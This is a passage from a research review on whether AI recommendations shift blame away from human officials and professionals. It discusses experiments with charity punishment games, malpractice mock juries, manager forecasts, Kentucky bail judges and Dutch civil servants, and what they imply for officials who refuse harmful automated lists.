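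These experiments use full automation as the baseline, so they show how much more blame an official risks when her agency gives her a veto. They don't test whether she would be blamed more or less than an official who had drawn up the list herself.

### Which features move blame most

The experiments used different scales, but converting each change into a percentage of the full scale makes them roughly comparable:

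| What changed in the story | Human side | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hack instead of asking only for money | +37 | −27 |
| The hiring system gave sex as its reason instead of experience | +20 (firm) | +8 (not significant) |
| The driver's AI assistant was on before a crash | −14 | +24 |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank, not just to make money | −7 | +31 |
| The AI had a human-like description | +7 (company, not significant) | +11 |

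The row for the driver shows responsibility ratings and the others show blame or fault, so small differences between rows mean little.

How much blame the human received depended most on control and intention. Blame for Brown rose by more than a third of the scale when he chose the crime himself, and the experiments on manual mode suggest that even nominal control matters. The people who had built or used the system also received much more blame when a norm was broken. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind mainly affected how much blame the AI itself received.

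People blamed the AI heavily when it chose the crime and less when it only carried one out, but a large change in the AI's blame didn't guarantee a large change in the human's. When the AI named the crime, its blame rose by 31 points and Brown's fell by only 7. An official who sees newspapers attacking "the algorithm" therefore can't conclude that they will spare her, particularly if she knew what the list would do.

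## Blame for following AI advice compared with blame for rejecting it

An official who signs a harmful list risks blame, but people may also blame her if she returns the list and something goes wrong. Her incentive to refuse depends on how much more blame she risks by signing than by returning the list, and Premise 2 covers only the blame for signing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official with no adviser would get 60 points of blame for stopping the payments and 20 for refusing to stop them, a difference of 40. An AI system then recommends stopping them. If the recommendation lowers the blame for stopping to 50 and the blame for refusing to 10, premise 2 is true, but the difference is still 40 points, so her incentive to refuse is unchanged. If it instead leaves the blame for stopping at 60 and raises the blame for refusing to 40, premise 2 is false, but the difference shrinks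 to 20 points, so her incentive to refuse is weaker.

In Ozer and colleagues' first study, the American judge got slightly more blame both for following the algorithm and for overruling it, so the algorithm barely changed which choice drew less blame. Experiments with money and with mock jurors found larger differences.

### Paying to punish a selfish choice

Leib and colleagues ran a punishment game that covered selfish and generous choices, made with and without advice. Fifty-one people and GPT-4 wrote the advice, some of it favouring the selfish choice and some the generous one. Sixty decision-makers then chose how to divide 100 points, worth £4, between themselves and a United Nations platform that offsets carbon emissions. The selfish option gave them all 100 points. The generous option gave them 60 and the platform 40.

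The evaluators were a representative sample of 633 Americans. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost 3 points for every point spent. For example, an evaluator who spent 10 points (£0.40) took 30 points (£1.20) from someone who had chosen selfishly, leaving that person with 70. Punishment did not affect the charity's share.

Every evaluator made ten such decisions, one for each combination of choice and advice. They learned what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they didn't read it. They also knew that the researchers would pick a tenth of them at random and carry out one of their decisions on a real person. On average they spent the following:

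| Advice | Selfish choice | Generous choice | Extra punishment for selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 | 3.49 |
| AI, be selfish | 4.33 | 2.21 | 2.12 |
| Human, be selfish | 4.35 | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| AI, be generous | 6.03 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
| Human, be generous | 6.21 | 1.71 | 4.50 |

(The paper prints 1.17 for the last generous choice, but its own regression implies 1.71.)

Evaluators spent about a fifth less on punishing a selfish choice when an AI had recommended it than when the decision-maker had received no advice. They spent about 11 per cent more than in the no-advice case when the decision-maker had ignored an AI's advice to be generous. So premise 2 holds here for punishment, at least compared with deciding alone.

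When the advice was selfish, evaluators punished people who had listened to an AI about as much as people who had listened to a human. Punishment was 0.02 points lower for those who had listened to an AI, on a 20-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That estimate is much more precise than most null findings in this field. If people judged like these evaluators, an official who replaced her caseworkers with software would gain almost no extra leniency.

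The decision-makers knew exactly what the charity would lose, so they weren't making an honest mistake. That makes the experiment more relevant to refusal than most studies of wrong advice are, and it counts against the idea that advice excuses only people who couldn't have known better. But the charity lost only £1.60, and many people would see nothing wrong in keeping the money. Carro and Lagnado's readers were far less forgiving of a man who robbed a bank on an AI's instructions.

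### The price of ignoring selfish advice

The last column of the table comes closest to the official's choice. Without an adviser, people who chose selfishly received 3.49 more points of punishment than people who chose generously. When an AI had recommended selfishness, the difference was 2.12 points, about 39 per cent less. Most of that reduction (1.08 points) came from lighter punishment of people who followed the advice, and the other 0.29 came from slightly heavier punishment of people who ignored it and gave to the charity.

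Leib and colleagues expected evaluators to spend almost nothing on punishing generous people, whatever the advice. But evaluators punished generous people slightly more if they had ignored selfish advice. This increase was statistically clear for human advice, and it did not detectably differ when the advice came from an AI. Some evaluators seem to dislike people who ignore advice, even bad advice.

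To find out how much of the pattern was a reward for obedience, Leib and colleagues compared people who ignored advice with people who followed it. Generous people lost 0.50 points for ignoring advice, and selfish people lost 1.78. Evaluators cared a little about whether people obeyed the advice and much more about what it told them to do. If they had cared only about obedience, the two losses would have been equal.

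Being selfish was still more profitable than being generous in every version. It earned 40 points more, and the extra punishment removed only about 10 points without advice and 6 after selfish AI advice.

Each evaluator judged people with both kinds of adviser, one after the other, and may have wanted to treat them consistently. This may have made AI and human advisers look more alike than they would to, say, a newspaper reader, who normally sees a single case.

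### Why responsibility and punishment came apart

After each punishment, evaluators divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.79 for a human adviser and 35.74 for an AI. Evaluators therefore held people slightly more responsible for following an AI than a human, as attribution theory predicts, but didn't punish them more.

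Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons. Evaluators may have believed the AI's followers were more responsible but not thought the difference worth paying for. Some may have given the answers they thought they should give. The responsibility scale also made evaluators think about the adviser, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. In a follow-up survey, 34 per cent of those who correctly predicted the punishment results said punishment should focus on decision-makers, not advisers.

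The 155 evaluators who never spent a point in the punishment task divided responsibility between human and AI advisers in much the same way as the 478 who did, so the mismatch doesn't come from people who ignored the task.

The simplest proposed explanation, which a rough calculation supports, is that a 2-point gap in responsibility is too small to affect punishment noticeably. When a selfish person had followed human advice rather than defied it, evaluators moved about 22 points of responsibility to the adviser and spent 1.86 points less on punishment. At that rate, a 2-point gap should change punishment by about 0.17 points, which is well within the experiment's margin of error, so the responsibility and punishment results may be consistent.

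### Doctors who accept or reject a recommendation

Unlike decision-makers in the charity game, who knew what each option would do, a doctor usually doesn't know which treatment will go wrong. If a patient sues, a jury judges the choice with hindsight. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a national sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge such a case as potential jurors.

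In the story, a hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

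Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, rather than on lay jurors. Sorting the ratings by the dose the patient received makes the AI's influence easier to see:

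| Who judged | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | Unusual dose, AI recommended it | Unusual dose, AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The physicians' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

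In 2020, Americans rated a doctor's choice of dose 1.22 points more reasonable when it followed the AI's recommendation than when the doctor chose the same dose against the AI's advice. The difference was the same for standard and nonstandard doses. Keeping to standard care raised ratings by 0.68 points, so following the AI affected ratings more than following normal medical practice did.

The comparison between the two middle columns is the most relevant to refusal. In 2020, participants rated a doctor who rejected advice to try an unusual dose as less reasonable (4.55) than one who followed it (5.09), even though the doctor who rejected it kept to the accepted rule. Keeping to the rule didn't give this doctor the full protection that an official might hope for when overruling a system.

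In the later American sample, the AI's support changed ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before, and participants rated accepting and rejecting unusual advice about the same. Among German adults, it changed them by 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI between the two studies, but changes in the wording or the survey panel could also have reduced the effect.

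Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting unusual advice as statistically equivalent in all three of their groups. They counted two averages as equivalent if the difference was less than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points on this scale. Even the clear 0.54-point gap in 2020 therefore counted as equivalent, though a doctor or an insurer might not consider that gap negligible.

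Uneven exclusions also weaken the 2020 figures. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 participants for failing questions about the story, and the number excluded varied widely between versions. If each version started with about 515 people, it lost between 22 and 45 per cent of them. The remaining groups may have differed in more than the story they read, although Tobia and colleagues report that including everyone didn't change the conclusions.

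Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice more favorably than those who rejected it. Because neither study included a doctor without an AI system, the results can't show whether participants excused doctors who accepted the advice or thought worse of those who rejected it.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues included the missing baseline in a study published in *NEJM AI* and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

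The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Some participants read nothing about AI, and others read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality or had found it. In the stroke case, they sided with the patient as follows:

| The AI system | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Just over 56% |
| Also missed the bleed | 50% |
| Found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

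People blamed the radiologist slightly less, if at all, when the AI also missed the bleed. The difference was 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 260 people in each version. When the AI had found the bleed, blame rose by about 18 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Bernstein calls this increase an "AI penalty".

He suggests that people think AI is almost infallible and would sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it if they knew it wasn't. Some participants were therefore told how often the AI was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, participants who knew the false omission rate (the share of the AI's "nothing found" results that are wrong) sided with the patient a third of the time, compared with half the time for those who didn't. Perhaps knowing the rate reminded them that some bleeds are hard for anyone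 to find. An official who overrules a system could similarly point to its record of mistakes, if her agency publishes it.

Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist rejected the warning and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7 per cent when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it.

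The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist who used no AI, although they come from different samples. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or for looking twice. A version in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's result on screen both times would distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, the result supports the American judge study's suggestion that officials should show they used their own judgement. The benefits official could note her own view in the file before the software shows its recommendation. If she then rejects the recommendation and is wrong, people may judge her hardly more harshly than if she had worked without the software.

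### Advice as an excuse and as evidence

Advice can excuse a person who follows it, so that she is blamed less than if she had decided without advice. It can also count as evidence against a person who rejects it, so that she is blamed more than if she had received none. Either effect makes following draw less blame than rejecting, but only the first makes premise 2 true. Only experiments that include a no-advice version can separate the two.

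Two of the experiments measured both effects for the same harmful act:

| | Followed bad advice | No adviser | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spent on punishing a selfish choice | 4.33 | 5.41 | 6.03 |
| Mock jurors siding against the radiologist | 50% | 56% | Nearly 75% |

The excuse was larger in the charity game, at 1.08 points compared with 0.62. For the radiologist, the evidence effect was about three times as large as the excuse.

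A likely reason is that the advice revealed different things in the two cases. The AI's warning shows that the bleed was visible on the scan, which undermines the radiologist's best defence, that nobody could have seen it. Whether the person could have prevented the harm is central to Malle and colleagues' account, and a correct warning practically shows that they could have. The decision-makers in the charity game learned nothing new from advice to be generous, so ignoring it could make them seem more determined to be selfish, but not more careless.

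This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments differ in almost everything else. *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006) also reports a different pattern. Participants found less fault with a doctor who followed a computerised decision aid, but about as much fault with one who defied it as with one who had no aid. People may have trusted decision aids less 20 years ago, and so been less shocked when a doctor overruled one.

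The evidence effect could matter more to the benefits official than any of the earlier findings about sharing blame with a machine. Even if readers would blame her just as much for signing a bad list when software had prepared it, she might still sign to avoid being the person who ignored a correct warning.

### When refusing causes no harm

Each mock juror judged someone whose decision had already hurt a patient. The doctor who rejected the AI's advice and the radiologist who dismissed its warning both turned out to be wrong. By contrast, an official who refuses to carry out an unlawful act may be right, and her refusal might not hurt anyone.

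Suppose that a benefits list contains 50 people who all qualify for their payments, and the system selected them because they had complained about the agency. The official returns the list, so the 50 people keep their money. The software's recommendation isn't evidence that she did wrong, because there was no danger for it to find. The most similar case in these experiments is the person who gave to charity despite an AI's advice to be selfish. Evaluators increased that person's punishment by only 0.29 points out of 20. The 6.03 points for rejecting generous advice don't apply to the official, because those people rejected good advice to do something worse.

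The original list of 400 is less clear-cut, because returning it also continues payments to the 370 people who don't qualify. If one of them has been collecting a dead relative's pension, a newspaper could report that the system flagged him and the official let the money continue. Like the mock jurors, readers would then know that the warning was correct, and they might forget the 30 people the official protected.

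This can happen only if someone finds out about the warning. A caseworker's spoken doubts may go unrecorded, whereas software can easily store each recommendation with the official's response. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals already keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. In a benefits office, such a log would make it easier to show that an official had ignored a sound warning. It would also show if she had objected to an unlawful list and a superior had gone ahead anyway.

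These findings also may not apply to government, because mock jurors and paid evaluators have no stake in the decision, while a minister who ordered the cuts does. He may punish the official for refusing, even if nobody suffers as a result, by denying her a promotion or moving her to another office. An AI recommendation could make it easier for him to present her refusal as incompetence. None of these experiments measured that kind of punishment.

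An official may also suspect that a list is unlawful without being sure. If she refuses, fraud continues, and a court later decides that the list was lawful, her refusal will look much like the radiologist's mistake. The evidence effect is therefore likely to discourage refusal most when she has doubts about a list but can't yet prove anything is wrong with it.

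## What officials and managers expect to be blamed for

Premise 3 is that officials expect observers to blame them less when they have followed AI advice. This expectation can influence their choices even if it is wrong. The evidence for this premise is weak. Court officials who talked about their software didn't mention protection from blame, and managers in one experiment treated an AI as a worse scapegoat than a human expert. The best support comes from bail judges in Kentucky, but expected blame is only one of several explanations for the judges' behavior.

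Researchers can ask officials what they expect to be blamed for, or infer it from what they do. But officials may not admit to using software to avoid blame, and their behaviour usually has more than one possible explanation. An official who approves 95 of every 100 recommendations may be trying to avoid blame, but she may also think the system is usually right, or have only 20 minutes to review 400 files.

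### What court officials said about their software

Political scientists have long suspected that officials welcome rules and formulas as protection from blame. *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) cites Christopher Hood, who lists algorithms and computer programs among the tools officials use to avoid blame. A formula limits an official's discretion and therefore her responsibility. Hartmann and Wenzelburger expected to find this motive in criminal justice, where a new crime by a released offender can make the news.

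Hartmann and Wenzelburger visited Eau Claire County in Wisconsin, which uses a program called COMPAS to sort people into low, medium and high risk of reoffending. The program's assessment is based on 137 questions and informs plea negotiations, sentences and treatment. They interviewed six people, including lawyers, administrators and senior public officials, and found "no clear-cut evidence" that avoiding blame mattered to the interviewees.

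The interviewees talked about guesswork instead. One compared a judge without a risk score to someone throwing darts, and said people who used the available information could at least decide "with a clear conscience". That remark is closer to premise 1 than to premise 3, because it concerns how decision-makers feel about their own decisions.

Another passage does suggest that people expect blame, but for not using the software. An interviewee explained that when lawyers now bring a plea agreement to court, the judge first asks whether anyone has done a COMPAS assessment. A lawyer who says no had "better have a reason". That lawyer is in a similar position to the radiologist whom mock jurors punished for dismissing a correct warning. People in that courthouse have learned that they must explain ignoring the tool, but that doesn't mean they expect to be excused for following it.

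Six interviews can't show that the motive is absent. Hartmann and Wenzelburger considered blame a sensitive subject and didn't ask about it directly, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have preferred not to bring it up. The county had also applied to be a pioneer of this approach, and most of the interviewees had helped decide whether and how to adopt the software, so they had reasons to praise its accuracy. The paper is also a little inconsistent. Its introduction says the chance to deflect blame "seems to affect their decision-making", but its conclusion says nobody gave this as a reason for following the software.

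### Managers with someone to blame

An experiment can get around people's reluctance to admit they want a scapegoat by varying how much they would gain from having one. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) did this in *Managerial advice-taking* with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, who all had a budget and at least one subordinate.

The managers imagined running a business that makes walking frames. They had to decide how many to produce in the coming year, and they earned slightly more if their number was close to actual sales. An adviser, either a marketing expert or an AI, gave them a forecast that they could change. The forecast was the same for everyone, and it was bad. Aschauer and colleagues calculated it as

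new forecast = 0.7 × last year's sales + 0.3 × last year's forecast

In a growing market, this formula tends to lag behind. Suppose the business sold 240,000 frames last year and the adviser had forecast 220,000. The new forecast is 168,000 + 66,000 = 234,000, which is less than last year's sales.

All the managers read that if their forecast missed actual sales by more than 10 per cent, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. About two in five were also told that they wouldn't have to justify anything if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it was. These managers could blame the adviser, but only if they accepted a forecast they had reason to distrust.

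On average, managers changed the forecast by the following amounts:

| Adviser | No exemption | Exemption for leaving the forecast alone |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers who could blame the marketing expert changed the forecast about half as much as those who couldn't, but being able to blame the AI didn't reduce how much managers changed it. The managers thought the AI no less competent than the expert and trusted it no less, so Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an AI one.

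If that is right, premise 3 fails for an official whose agency replaces her caseworkers with software. She would expect to lose protection from blame. The experiment does not apply to an official who used to decide alone, because every manager in it had an adviser.

The result is fragile, though. The exemption's effect differed between the two advisers with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Aschauer and colleagues also excluded 82 of the 225 managers they recruited, because they failed questions about the instructions. This left only 23 managers in the group that could blame the expert, compared with 43 in the group that had the same expert but no exemption. If each group began with about 56 people, the first lost nearly 60 per cent of them and the second less than a quarter, so the managers who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their instructions.

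The managers' reasoning is also unclear. The exemption applied equally with either adviser, and no real superior had to be persuaded, so a manager who only wanted to avoid writing a justification should have accepted the AI's forecast too. Aschauer and colleagues argue from this that the managers weren't simply avoiding a chore. But it also means their own explanation requires managers to have worried about a sceptical boss whom the instructions had ruled out. Perhaps the managers brought that habit from work. Nobody asked them how much blame they expected with each adviser.

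The managers rated how responsible they felt for the final forecast, and those with the exemption felt less responsible whichever adviser they had. When the adviser was the AI, the exemption lowered felt responsibility but hardly changed behaviour. This is a reason not to infer one from the other, as an argument about refusal might easily do.

### Whether a chatbot would make a better scapegoat

Aschauer and colleagues found that, among managers who could blame the AI, those who rated it as socially competent changed its forecast by 4.48 per cent on average, while the others changed it by 6.85 per cent. The smaller change suggests that the first group was more willing to use the AI as a scapegoat. The idea is that a good scapegoat must be able to take criticism and defend its advice in front of the boss.

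The term "socially competent" overstates what the questionnaire measured, which was how comfortable managers felt about interacting with such a system. They answered it after making their forecast, and each half of the comparison contains only about 16 people. The pattern is also not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Managers who are at ease with AI may accept its forecasts for reasons unrelated to blame.

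The AI in this experiment was only a written description. Aschauer and colleagues speculate that managers would be more willing to share responsibility with a system that speaks. Current assistants can answer questions about a forecast and apologize when it is wrong, so a manager might find it more natural to say that the assistant had misled him, though this is conjecture. Joo's studies give some reason to doubt that the excuse would work, since a human-like description increased blame of the AI without clearly reducing blame of anyone else, but managers may not know that.

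A direct test would give managers the same bad forecast either on a dashboard or in conversation with a chatbot. Before deciding whether to change it, they would estimate how harshly their boss would judge them for each choice. If it is easier to shift blame onto a chatbot than onto a dashboard, managers who used the chatbot should expect less blame and correct the forecast less.

Many employers grant an exemption like the one in the experiment, asking for reasons only when someone departs from a recommendation. Fildes and Goodwin, cited by Aschauer and colleagues, found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. If the benefits official must write a paragraph only for each name she strikes out, she may approve more of the list even if she expects no leniency for its errors.

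### Handing over the whole decision

In 2017, after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a sharp rise in ticket prices. The explanation did little to calm the public, and the head of Germany's cartel office said that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way and whether they try to.

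Feier and colleagues had 149 participants at a German university each solve ten visual puzzles. The participants then chose whose answers would determine another participant's pay. One group chose between their own answers and another person's, and the other group chose between their own and an algorithm's. The researchers set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room, so neither option was better on average.

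The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units, worth €4. These evaluators made a separate decision for each combination of choice and result. On average, they added the following amounts:

| | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Person available, success | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Person available, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 |
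| Algorithm available, success | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Algorithm available, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 4.4 units (44 cents) more than people who had failed on their own. Those who had delegated to another person got only 1 unit more. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

The comparison is less clear than that. The 4.4-unit gain is statistically significant and the 1-unit gain isn't, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, the two gains differ by 3.5 units, with a margin of error of about 5. Evaluators also gave 3.2 units more to people who had delegated to the algorithm and succeeded. That gain isn't significant, but it is similar in size to the 4.4-unit gain, so evaluators may have liked the choice to use an algorithm regardless of the outcome. Evaluators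 paid a bonus on average even after failures, so "blame" here means a smaller reward.

The share of people who delegated is more relevant to premise 3. If people had expected leniency for a machine's mistakes, more of them should have delegated to the machine. But 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each extra mistake that people believed they had made, however, raised the odds of delegating by about 50 per cent.

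Feier and colleagues infer that people didn't foresee the evaluators' leniency. That is plausible, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial preference for the machine. People also stood to gain less than half a euro by exploiting the leniency, and those who noticed it may have cared more about getting the other participant paid.

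Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the machine?*, studied a decision that people would have more reason to avoid. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine being a senior executive who predicts the future performance of ten software engineers. Half read that the company would promote the engineers predicted to perform best, and half that it would dismiss those predicted to perform worst. Participants could make the predictions themselves or let an algorithm make them. If people use algorithms to escape blame, they should choose the algorithm more often for dismissals than for promotions.

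They did so only 4.4 percentage points more often, which was not a significant difference. The margin of error is roughly 10 points, so this experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect either. Overall, only 23 per cent used the algorithm. In their abstract, Maasland and Weißmüller still mention a "tendency" to delegate dismissals, which is more than their tests support.

Seeing the algorithm at work made a larger difference. Half the participants first watched it make ten practice predictions and saw its errors. This lowered their use of it by 15 points, although its predictions were about as accurate as people's own. Confidence in its forecasts also strongly predicted who would use it. So people's choices depended mainly on how good they thought the algorithm was, as in the puzzle experiment.

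However, participants in this study had little blame to avoid. The engineers were fictional, and no boss or dismissed employee would ask for an explanation. Aschauer and colleagues mention an experiment by Stout and colleagues in which people who expected to justify their decisions preferred to leave travel arrangements to software. Perhaps people try to avoid blame only when they think they will have to answer to someone. The benefits official does, so these two studies may understate how much expected blame matters to her.

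### Bail judges in Kentucky

Judges face criticism for their decisions. In Kentucky, they can set money bail, which a defendant must put up to leave jail. By early 2011, judges there could already see whether a defendant's computed risk of being rearrested or failing to appear in court was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

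In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses this change to separate the effect of an algorithm's recommendation from the effect of its prediction. The software calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, so the recommendation gave judges no new prediction about the defendant. If judges changed their decisions anyway, the cause must have been something other than a better prediction.

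Albright's proposal is that the recommendation made mistakes cheaper for the judge. In a simplified version of the model, a judge releases a defendant without money bail when

p × c < d

where p is the chance of misconduct, c is what the misconduct would cost the judge, and d is the cost that the judge attaches to keeping the person in jail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.2, c is 10 and d is 1.8. The expected cost of leniency is 2, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame and lowers c to 8, the expected cost falls to 1.6 and the judge releases the defendant. The defendant is no less risky than before. With a p of 0.4, the judge would set money bail in either case, so the recommendation changes only fairly close decisions.

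Albright found that after the policy began, lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50 per cent relative to high-risk cases, which received no lenient recommendation. For cases just below the high-risk cut-off, the rise was about 40 per cent.

Part of this may have happened because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored until then. Albright checked this using decisions around the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't, and estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the rest leaves an increase of 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, though judges could presumably have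 seen without software that these defendants were low risk.

This is good evidence that recommendations influence judges independently of the predictions behind them, but much weaker evidence about what judges expected. Albright says only that the results are consistent with shared blame, and has described the idea in different ways. Albright's March 2024 draft, which put the effect for marginal cases at 50 per cent, suggested that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover". The 2025 version refers to reduced liability, in a broad sense that includes blame, and an abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

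Judges could have followed the recommendation without thinking about blame. A judge can't tell from "moderate risk" alone whether the risk is acceptable, and the recommendation supplied the policymakers' answer. Some judges may have accepted it as sound guidance, and others may have felt bound to respect an official policy. Bail decisions take only minutes, so the recommendation may also have served as a convenient default. Researchers could test whether judges wanted to share blame by checking whether the recommendation had a larger effect on judges who were about to face voters, or in cases where a mistake was more likely to reach the news.

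The result also doesn't show that an algorithm gives officials more cover than other official recommendations do. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, a much simpler tool, in which calculation errors had made some recommendations too high or too low. Judges' sentences moved with the errors. If judges expect any official recommendation to protect them from blame, software gives them no more protection than a printed table would.

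Other research on the same reform suggests that the effect was less durable. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Megan Stevenson found that pretrial release in Kentucky rose right after the reform, but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. These findings don't contradict Albright's, which concern the type of bail in the period up to 2013. But if the early change happened because judges expected the recommendation to shield them from blame, either they stopped expecting this or something else came to outweigh it. Judges may have learned from a few widely reported crimes by released defendants that the recommendation didn't protect them, though this is a guess.

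The recommendation in Kentucky also favoured the defendant. If judges did expect it to protect them from blame, that made them more willing to spare people a burden they might otherwise have imposed for fear of criticism. Albright describes a similar case at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where David Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time. Officials who want protection from blame may therefore follow lenient advice as readily as harsh advice. The argument about refusal concerns harsh advice, but both of these recommendations were lenient.

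### Dutch civil servants after a scandal

If officials expected more leniency for following an algorithm than for following a person, we would expect them to defer to algorithms more. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for such deference, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The paper also discusses a theory that automation acts as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge.

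Participants imagined sitting on a school board that has hired three teachers for a trial year and can keep two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others that consultants had. Both versions described the score as 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so the two sources always conflicted.

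In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent dropped the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from an algorithm, compared with 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants. The published confidence interval for the difference extends about 5 points either way. The result was the same in a second experiment with 904 citizens and in the one with civil servants.

This is only indirect evidence against the idea that officials see algorithms as better cover than human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc didn't ask participants how much blame they expected, and nobody would hold them to account for a decision about an imaginary teacher. Around four in five participants in the first experiment dropped the teacher with the worst written assessment, and they could have defended that choice by pointing to the personnel office instead of the score. The experiments also had no version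 in which the board decided without a score, so they can't show whether having one, from an algorithm or a human expert, makes people expect less blame.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing their experiment with civil servants. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and their decisions discriminated against minorities. Civil servants who had just seen this had good reason to expect blame for trusting an algorithm, which makes their answers harder to interpret. But the scandal can't explain the general pattern, because citizens had shown no special deference to algorithms before it.

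In the second experiment, citizens followed a low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan name than a typical Dutch one, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The civil servants didn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have feared being the next officials in the news, in which case expecting blame kept them from a harmful decision that the score supported. A simpler possibility is that civil servants discriminate less than the general public, or hide it better in surveys.

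### Asking officials directly

*Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI* (Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues, 2026), a study of German and Swiss municipal officials, addresses premise 3 more directly. It describes two survey experiments for which data collection was still under way in April 2026. In one, officials choose between hypothetical AI systems, to measure how they trade fairness and accountability against their own exposure to blame. The other tests whether officials see AI as a way to avoid blame. Hemesath and colleagues predict that officials facing a decision with serious consequences and a likely public backlash will want to hand authority to an AI, because nobody can easily see how it reached its answer.

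If officials do prefer AI for such decisions, they may want better information because more is at stake, rather than protection from blame. Offering some officials an outside consultant instead of the AI would help distinguish these motives. It would help even more to ask all of them, before they choose, how much blame they would expect after a bad result if they had followed the advice, rejected it or decided without any. Their answers would show whether they expect AI advice to protect them, and whether they expect more protection from it than from a person's advice.

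## Whether less expected blame would make officials refuse less

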